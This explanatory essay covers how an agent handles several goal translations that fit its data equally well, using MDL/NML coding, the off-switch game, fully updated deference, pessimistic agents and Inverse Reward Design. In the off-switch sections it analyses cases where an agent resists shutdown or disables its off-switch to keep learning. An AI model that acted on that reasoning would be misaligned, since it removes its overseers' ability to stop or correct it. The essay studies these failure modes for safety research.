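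If every bridge fits exactly, NML cannot distinguish between them. All the bridges give each possible reading the same probability, so the largest of those probabilities is the new model's own. The normalizing sum is therefore 1, the parametric complexity is 0, and NML gives the same predictions as the new model, however many bridges there are. Under refined MDL, the whole description length of an exact-fitting bridge is wasted. In the corridor where the sensor cannot distinguish left from right, for example, a two-part code uses at least 1 bit to name one of the mirror-image bridges, and that bit does not shorten the description of the readings.

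### Luckiness functions

Statisticians have a way to put preferences between hypotheses back into NML. They introduced it because the normalizing sum is often infinite. Suppose a bridge translates lengths by adding an unknown offset, and each measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. With 100 measurements whose average offset must lie within a 10-centimetre range, the complexity is about 5.3 bits. Each doubling of the range adds 1 bit, so with no limit on the range the complexity is infinite and NML does not exist.

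The solution is a luckiness function v, which gives each hypothesis a non-negative number. These numbers need not add up to 1. NML then uses the largest value of p_φ(x) × v(φ) instead of the largest p_φ(x). *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (2024) includes a limited range as the special case where v is 1 inside the range and 0 outside.

In the two-bridge example, suppose B is 2 bits longer than A, so v is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The larger product is 0.72 for a reading of 1 and 0.12 for a reading of 0. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.857 and 0.143. The regret is 0.07 bits if the reading is 1 and 2.07 bits if it is 0, so the user is lucky if the hypothesis with the larger v fits the data better.

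If v equals 2^(−K), the MDL estimator selects the same bridge as the shortest-bridge rule. But the preference for that bridge comes from v, which someone had to choose. *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (2020) similarly points out that complexity varies with the luckiness function the user selects.

Grünwald and Roos emphasize that a luckiness function can express a hope that simple hypotheses will predict well enough while data are scarce, and need not express a belief. Like Grünwald's defence of MDL as a strategy, this hope gives no reason to prefer one exact-fitting bridge over another.

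Their preferred default when the sum is infinite doesn't help with such bridges either. It sets aside the first few observations and makes v(φ) the probability that φ gave to them. Exact-fitting bridges gave those observations the same probability, so they all get the same v. A v that favours one of them must come from outside the data, and it then acts as a prior.

### Choosing between families of bridges

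Refined MDL is more useful for choosing between families of bridges that make different predictions. For each family, the agent adds the code length of the data under the best-fitting member to the family's parametric complexity, then chooses the family with the smallest total. If there are infinitely many families, it must also add the bits needed to name the family. Grünwald explains that without these bits, someone could put every hypothesis in its own family. Each family would then have a complexity of 0, and the agent would choose whichever hypothesis happened to fit best. With these bits included, refined MDL for one-member families is the same as the two-part code.

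Suppose one family contains a single bridge, through which the old model gives a reading of 1 a probability of one half. Another contains a bridge for every probability θ. After ten readings, the fixed bridge needs 10 bits whatever they were. The flexible family has a complexity of 2.22 bits:

| Number of 1s in ten readings | Fixed bridge | Best-fitting flexible bridge | Flexible family with complexity |
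|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 8.81 | 11.03 |
| 8 | 10 | 7.22 | 9.44 |

The flexible family always fits at least as well, but with seven 1s the improvement is too small to justify its flexibility.

Counting parameters does not always give the right penalty. Grünwald describes two formulas from psychophysics that relate a physical quantity, such as light intensity x, to a perceived one, such as brightness y. Each is a simple bridge from a physical model to a perceptual one. Stevens' formula is y = ax^b and Fechner's is y = a ln(x + b), both with added noise, and each has two parameters, a and b. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's formula, yet Stevens' formula fitted 67 per cent of them better. Stevens' formula can fit more patterns, including accidental ones, so it has a higher parametric complexity.

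This protection covers accidental fits to the data but not accidental or perverse translations of the goal, because complexity measures how many different predictions a family can make. A family of a thousand bridges that all fit exactly but send the agent to a thousand different places has a complexity of 0, the same as a family with only one of them.

People's labels change this by making bridges distinguishable. In the flaw-limit example, suppose people label n crystals, each with a different number of flaws between 1 and 1,023. Each bridge accepts the crystals up to its limit and rejects the rest, so only n + 1 patterns of labels are possible. For each pattern, some bridge gives it a probability of 1, so the normalizing sum is n + 1. The complexity is 1 bit for one label and about 3.5 bits for ten, and it reaches the two-part code's 10 bits only when people have labeled all 1,023 crystals.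 After comparing a family with its rivals this way, the agent still has to decide whether to average over the family's members or act on one of them.

### Bits of regret and loss of utility

NML limits the worst-case loss in bits, but a code that does this can be a poor guide to action, even for a cautious agent. For a crystal with one flaw, NML gives each label a probability of one half because at least one bridge predicts each label with certainty, although 1,023 of the 1,024 bridges accept the crystal. An equal mixture of the bridges gives rejection a probability of 1/1,024. It would need 10 bits to encode that label, but an agent that thinks the bridges equally likely has good reason to accept the crystal.

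NML's calculation does not depend on the stakes either. Suppose action a is worth 1 if bridge A is correct and 0 if B is, while action b is worth 0 if A is correct and 1 if B is. An agent that wants to minimize its worst expected loss of utility should toss a fair coin to choose between them, which limits the expected loss to 0.5 under either bridge. If b is instead worth 9 when B is correct, the agent should choose a only one time in ten, which limits the expected loss to 0.9. NML's probabilities for the sensor are 0.6 and 0.4 in both cases.

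When bridges fit exactly, their coding regret doesn't indicate how much utility an agent would lose by choosing the wrong one. In the corridor with the ambiguous sensor, either mirror-image bridge encodes every possible series of readings with zero regret, but an agent that commits to the wrong bridge loses all the utility it could have had.

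## Should the agent ask or act cautiously instead?

Both rules tell the agent how to act while it is unsure which bridge is right. It may be able to remove that uncertainty by asking the people who set its goal. Otherwise, it can look for an action with acceptable results under every bridge it takes seriously.

### Asking the programmers

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from a website about mathematics and AI alignment, considers an agent that searches its new model for "diamond" and finds several matches. According to the article, the agent would do better to ask the programmers than to optimize a probabilistic mix of the matches, especially if the matches imply different strategies.

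The article compares the carbon-14 problem, which the agent can't settle by studying neutrons, to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone may know that chimpanzees have smaller frontal cortices than humans and lack recursive language, and still not know how much to care about them.

Before it can ask, the agent must find the programmers in its new model. If its goal describes programmers as made of carbon atoms and the new model contains only quantum fields, "programmer" needs a bridge as much as "diamond" does. The designers could define an answer as whatever arrives through a particular webcam, but this would not cover a replacement webcam, and a more general definition would itself have to be translated into the new model.

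A commenter below the article finds this difficulty artificial, because an agent that first learned what a programmer is from its perceptions could use the same method again when its model of physics changes. This is convincing for ordinary cases, where any sensible bridge will pick out the same people. The bridges might disagree about whether a computer simulation of a programmer counts, but the agent can ask the people on whom they agree. The reply doesn't help an agent whose designers defined "programmer" directly in terms of the old model's states and gave it no way to learn the concept.

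### What is an answer worth?

If asking is an available action, an agent using the mixture rule can calculate its value as it would for any other action. We can extend the example of bridges A, B and C, with weights of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, by adding an action c that succeeds only under C.

| Action | Utility if A is correct | Utility if B is correct | Utility if C is correct | Average by weight |
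|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.32 |
| h | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.832 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |

Without an answer, the agent takes h and expects 0.832. If it knew the right bridge, it could take a, b or c accordingly and always get 1. A reliable answer therefore adds 0.168 to what it expects, so it should ask if asking takes away no more than that. Narrower questions add less, with "Is it A?" adding 0.128 and "Is it C?" adding 0.04.

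An agent that commits to the shortest bridge is certain of A and already expects to get 1, so it will give up nothing for an answer. Under the mixture, however, the answer is worth more to it than to an agent that averages over the bridges, because without the answer it takes a, which yields only 0.64 on average.

If one action were best under all three bridges, the answer would not help either agent. This supports the article's remark that queries matter most when the matches imply different strategies.

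Answers can also be wrong. Suppose the person names the right bridge nine times in ten and otherwise names one of the other two at random. The value of asking then falls to about 0.074. If she says "C", the weight of C rises only to 0.43, and the agent still takes h. An agent can therefore have good reason to ask a question and still act against one of the possible answers.

### Will the agent keep listening?

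*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot has a reason to let people stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch the robot off. Its goal is to do what is best for her, but it is uncertain how much she would value the action. If she blocks the action exactly when it would harm her, waiting is never worse than acting. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot believes the action could either help or harm her.

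Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains the result with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant can book a hotel whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking immediately has an expected value of 10. If the assistant asks first, the owner has a 60 per cent chance of approving, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking immediately has an expected value of 40 and asking first has one of 40.5. The incentive to ask shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident.

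Neth points out that the result also depends on reliable communication. If the assistant always obeys the answer it hears, asking remains better in the first case as long as it mishears fewer than about 31 per cent of answers. In the second case, the limit is about 1.2 per cent.

A robot that is certain of the action's value has even less reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is optimal for it only if the person never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that deferring is never optimal for a machine without uncertainty when the human is boundedly rational. An agent that has committed to the shortest bridge is also certain, so if a person objects to its plan, it concludes that she is wrong.

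A mixture agent may end up in the same position once it has finished learning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, raised this objection to the work of Russell's group at Berkeley and called it the problem of fully updated deference. Once the agent expects to learn nothing more from people, its weights are fixed, and it maximizes one fixed average of utilities. If people then try to stop it, the agent learns nothing new about its goal from the attempt, so it has no reason to let them.

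Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It could ask about colours forever without learning that nobody wants the paperclips. An agent choosing among candidate bridges would have the same problem if its list left out the intended one.

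The agent may also resist shutdown before it has finished learning. Suppose people who know the right bridge want to shut the agent down and pursue the goal themselves, which would achieve 0.9. If the agent can't find out which bridge is right, its best action averages 0.832, so it should accept. But if it can stay on and find out while losing only 0.05, it expects 0.95 and prefers to avoid the shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats having no other source of this information as a third condition for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a reasonably rational human. An agent that does have another source may disable its off-switch, learn, and only then decide.

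An agent with good candidates and a correct understanding of people will update towards the intended bridge, so when it stops deferring, it will do what they wanted. But people most need an off-switch when they doubt that the designers got the candidates right.

Designers could instead reserve some weight for "none of these bridges", so that the agent never becomes certain. In the off-switch game, any remaining doubt about whether the action is good gives the robot some reason to wait for a rational human. But that reason can be weak. In the second hotel example, asking gains only 0.5, and a small rate of misheard answers cancels that gain. The agent would also need to assign utilities under a bridge that nobody has described.

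More communication does not reliably help either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) assumes free feedback and a rational human, yet finds that giving more information to the human or the AI can make the AI wait less often.

### Planning for the worst case

An agent that can't get an answer could ignore the weights and guard against bad outcomes. Under maximin, it chooses the action whose lowest utility across the bridges is highest. Under minimax regret, it calculates how far each action falls short of the best action under each bridge, then chooses the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.

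| Action | Lowest utility, all bridges | Largest regret, all bridges | Lowest utility, A and B only | Largest regret, A and B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With C on the list, neither rule singles out an action, although C has only 4 per cent of the weight. Without C, both choose h. Under minimax regret, the tie also depends on action c being available. If c were unavailable, every remaining action would do equally badly under C, so minimax regret would choose h even with C on the list.

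Randomizing breaks the tie but greatly lowers the expected value. The best lottery under both rules takes h 50 per cent of the time, c 45 per cent and b 5 per cent, so nearly half of the agent's choices suit a bridge that is almost certainly wrong. The lottery's expected value is 0.45 under every bridge, compared with a weighted average of 0.832 for h alone.

Even without C, a cautious agent can end up choosing an action with a lower average value. Suppose another action is worth 1 under A and 0.75 under B. With the original weights it averages 0.88, which is better than h, but an agent following either worst-case rule still chooses h because the new action does slightly worse than h under B.

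Caution can also discourage an agent from asking. Neth notes that agents which give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes refuse free information because it might mislead them. Suppose only A and B are possible, and a person names the right one nine times in ten. A plan to follow her answer has an expected utility of 0.9 under either bridge, more than the 0.8 that h guarantees. But after hearing "A", a maximin agent still considers B possible, so the lowest utility of action a is still 0 and the agent takes h. If it foresees this, it has no reason to ask.

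### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

To keep unlikely hypotheses from paralysing the agent, Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, applied the worst case only to the leading ones. Their agent ranks world models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the plan with the highest expected reward in the worst of those models. They did not discuss bridges, but the same procedure would give these choices in the example:

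| Value of β | Bridges considered | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.64 | A | a |
| From 0.64 to just below 0.96 | A and B | h |
| 0.96 or more | A, B and C | No action has a worst case above 0, so the agent asks |

At low values of β, the agent follows the shortest-bridge rule. As β rises it first compromises and then asks for help.

In the original design, the agent can let a mentor act in its place. The mentor may be a person or a policy that the designers trust. The agent defers to the mentor when its own worst-case value is zero. It also draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and defers if the mentor's value under those models exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin.

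Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of one half, and the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

Their main safety theorem shows that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given unprecedented event, even if the designers could not describe the event in advance. The proof uses a model identical to the true one, except that all rewards are zero once the event occurs. Observations cannot distinguish the two models until then, so the zero-reward model's weight stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. If β is high enough for the agent to consider the zero-reward model, any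 plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. A low-weight hypothesis that fits all the observations can be dangerous under the mixture rule, but here it makes the agent more cautious.

The probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c · w),

where w is the prior weight of the true model and c is the gloomy model's weight as a fraction of it. Suppose w is 0.01 and the gloomy model is 10 bits longer, so that c is 1/1,024. A guarantee of 95 per cent then requires β to be about 0.9999995. At β = 0.95, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. Letting the mentor act for a while first can raise the true model's weight. If it reached 0.5, a β of about 0.99998 would be enough.

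The theorem assumes that the true world model is on the agent's list and that a program with limited time and memory can recognize the event. The performance results also require the mentor's policy to be on the list of mentor models. There is no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and the exact calculation is intractable except for very simple classes of models. The theorem also does not rule out the mentor causing the event, or the agent repeating it afterwards.

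The pessimistic agent observes its rewards, so its leading models converge in their predictions of what its policy will earn. But an agent choosing among exact-fitting bridges never observes utility, so without labels from people it might keep compromising or asking indefinitely.

Pessimism helps when a deviant bridge is much shorter than the intended one. In the vault example, if the human-simulator bridge is 20 bits shorter than the direct one, the agent tampers with the camera under both the mixture rule and the shortest-bridge rule. An agent that plans for the worse of the two bridges guards the diamond, because guarding is worth at least 0.95 under each and tampering is worth nothing under the direct one. However, the agent would consider the direct bridge only if β were within a millionth of 1.

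### Inverse Reward Design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) tested caution in a small simulated world. They treated the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what she wants rather than a definition of it. She chose it with certain training situations in mind, so it is weak evidence of what she wants in other situations.

In their model, the posterior weight of a possible true reward function r is proportional to

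P(r) · exp(k · V(r)) / Z(r).

P(r) is the prior weight of candidate r, and V(r) is the score r gives to the behaviour that the written reward function produces in training. The number k measures how good the designer is at choosing reward functions, and Z(r) is the sum of exp(k · V) over all the reward functions she could have written. If two candidates score all training behaviour equally, the evidence cannot distinguish between them, just as observations cannot distinguish between bridges that fit exactly.

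The test world, Lavaland, is a grid where a robot must reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, but 5 per cent of the test map was lava, which the designer had forgotten to mention. In the easier conditions, the robot had an indicator for each type of terrain. In the harder ones, it received 50 numbers for each square and had no indicator for lava.

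One robot took the written reward literally, while the other sampled reward functions from the posterior and planned for the worst of them. The second, more cautious robot entered lava in a smaller share of runs. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labeled every square as grass, dirt or target, because it could mistake lava for a target. In another test, the readings from two sensors had always matched in training but differed on some new squares. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognized, much as the compromise action h satisfies both A and B.

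This experiment compares acting cautiously with committing to one reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose not to maximize the average reward, because an average ignores how much the candidates disagree. The results therefore don't show whether averaging would have kept the robot out of the lava.

They also found that the worst-case calculation worked better when it found the worst reward function separately for each step instead of finding one for the whole route. A route-wide calculation needs one sampled function that penalizes every dangerous terrain, while the stepwise version can use a different function for each terrain.

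Maximin's choice also depends on where the zero of each reward function is set. Suppose action x is worth 5 or 9 under two reward functions and action y is worth 6 under both. Maximin chooses y. If we subtract x's value from both actions under each function, x is worth 0 and y is worth 1 or −3, so maximin chooses x. Choosing by the average gives the same action either way, because each subtraction lowers both actions equally. In Lavaland the best results came from setting the zero at the average features of the training behaviour. Bridges already share a zero because they all lead back to the same utility function.

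The method's main drawback was that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as unfamiliar lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving this. They also warned that the method used only linear reward functions and could not work well if no candidate was close to the true reward function.

### Asking only in unfamiliar cases

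*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies an agent that consults a mentor unless its current state is close to one it has already asked about, in which case it acts alone. The goal is for the agent to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, with the total extra risk shrinking to zero as the period of operation grows. This is stricter than the usual goal in learning theory, which allows total losses to keep growing as long as the average loss per step shrinks to zero.

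A diamond-maker's success would depend on how it measures closeness. If it compares crystals only by their bonds, a carbon-14 crystal looks familiar and the agent won't ask about it. If it also compares neutrons, the crystal looks new. The choice of measure can therefore decide whether a carbon-14 crystal counts as diamond, which the agent should have asked a person.

If no mentor is available, an agent may be able to abstain. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, proves that an algorithm that acts in the first round whatever it encounters can suffer infinite expected losses in the worst case. A cautious algorithm's average loss can fall towards zero when the inputs are independent draws from one source. But if every input is far from anything familiar, there is no safe way to explore. The bound on losses also grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it is of little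 use for complicated worlds. Abstaining is even less useful for choosing among bridges that fit exactly, because the agent cannot tell them apart by waiting.

Minimax regret can also be used in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a method in which an adversary chooses game levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These tend to be levels where a proxy goal and the true goal require different behaviour. In a game called Cheese in the Corner, when only 1 per cent of the underlying levels distinguished the two goals, agents trained this way still learned the true goal, while agents trained on randomly drawn levels did not.

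The method needs a true score during training, which nobody has for an untranslated goal. But the way it chooses levels suggests how to pick which labels to request, starting with the cases where a wrong bridge would do the most harm.

### Delay, missed opportunities and thresholds

The main drawback of asking is delay, so questions are least useful for urgent decisions that will not recur. If waiting for an answer in the three-bridge example loses 0.2, asking yields at most 0.8, and the mixture agent should take h without asking. But if the agent will face the same choice a hundred times, one answer is worth up to 16.8, far more than the 0.2 lost by waiting once.

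To decide whether a question is worth people's time, the agent must value that time in units of its utility function. If the utility function counts only diamonds, a programmer's afternoon has no value, so the agent would take up a whole afternoon with questions to gain one extra diamond unless the designers limit how many it can ask.

Acting cautiously avoids the delay of asking but gives up opportunities. The agent loses little when a compromise exists, as h does for A and B, but a lot when the only safe course is to do nothing. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

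A pessimistic agent also needs a value for β, and small differences can matter. The agent takes h at β = 0.95 but stops and asks at 0.97. Designers can't choose the value from the safety guarantee's formula, because the formula depends on the prior weight of the true model, and they don't know which model is true.
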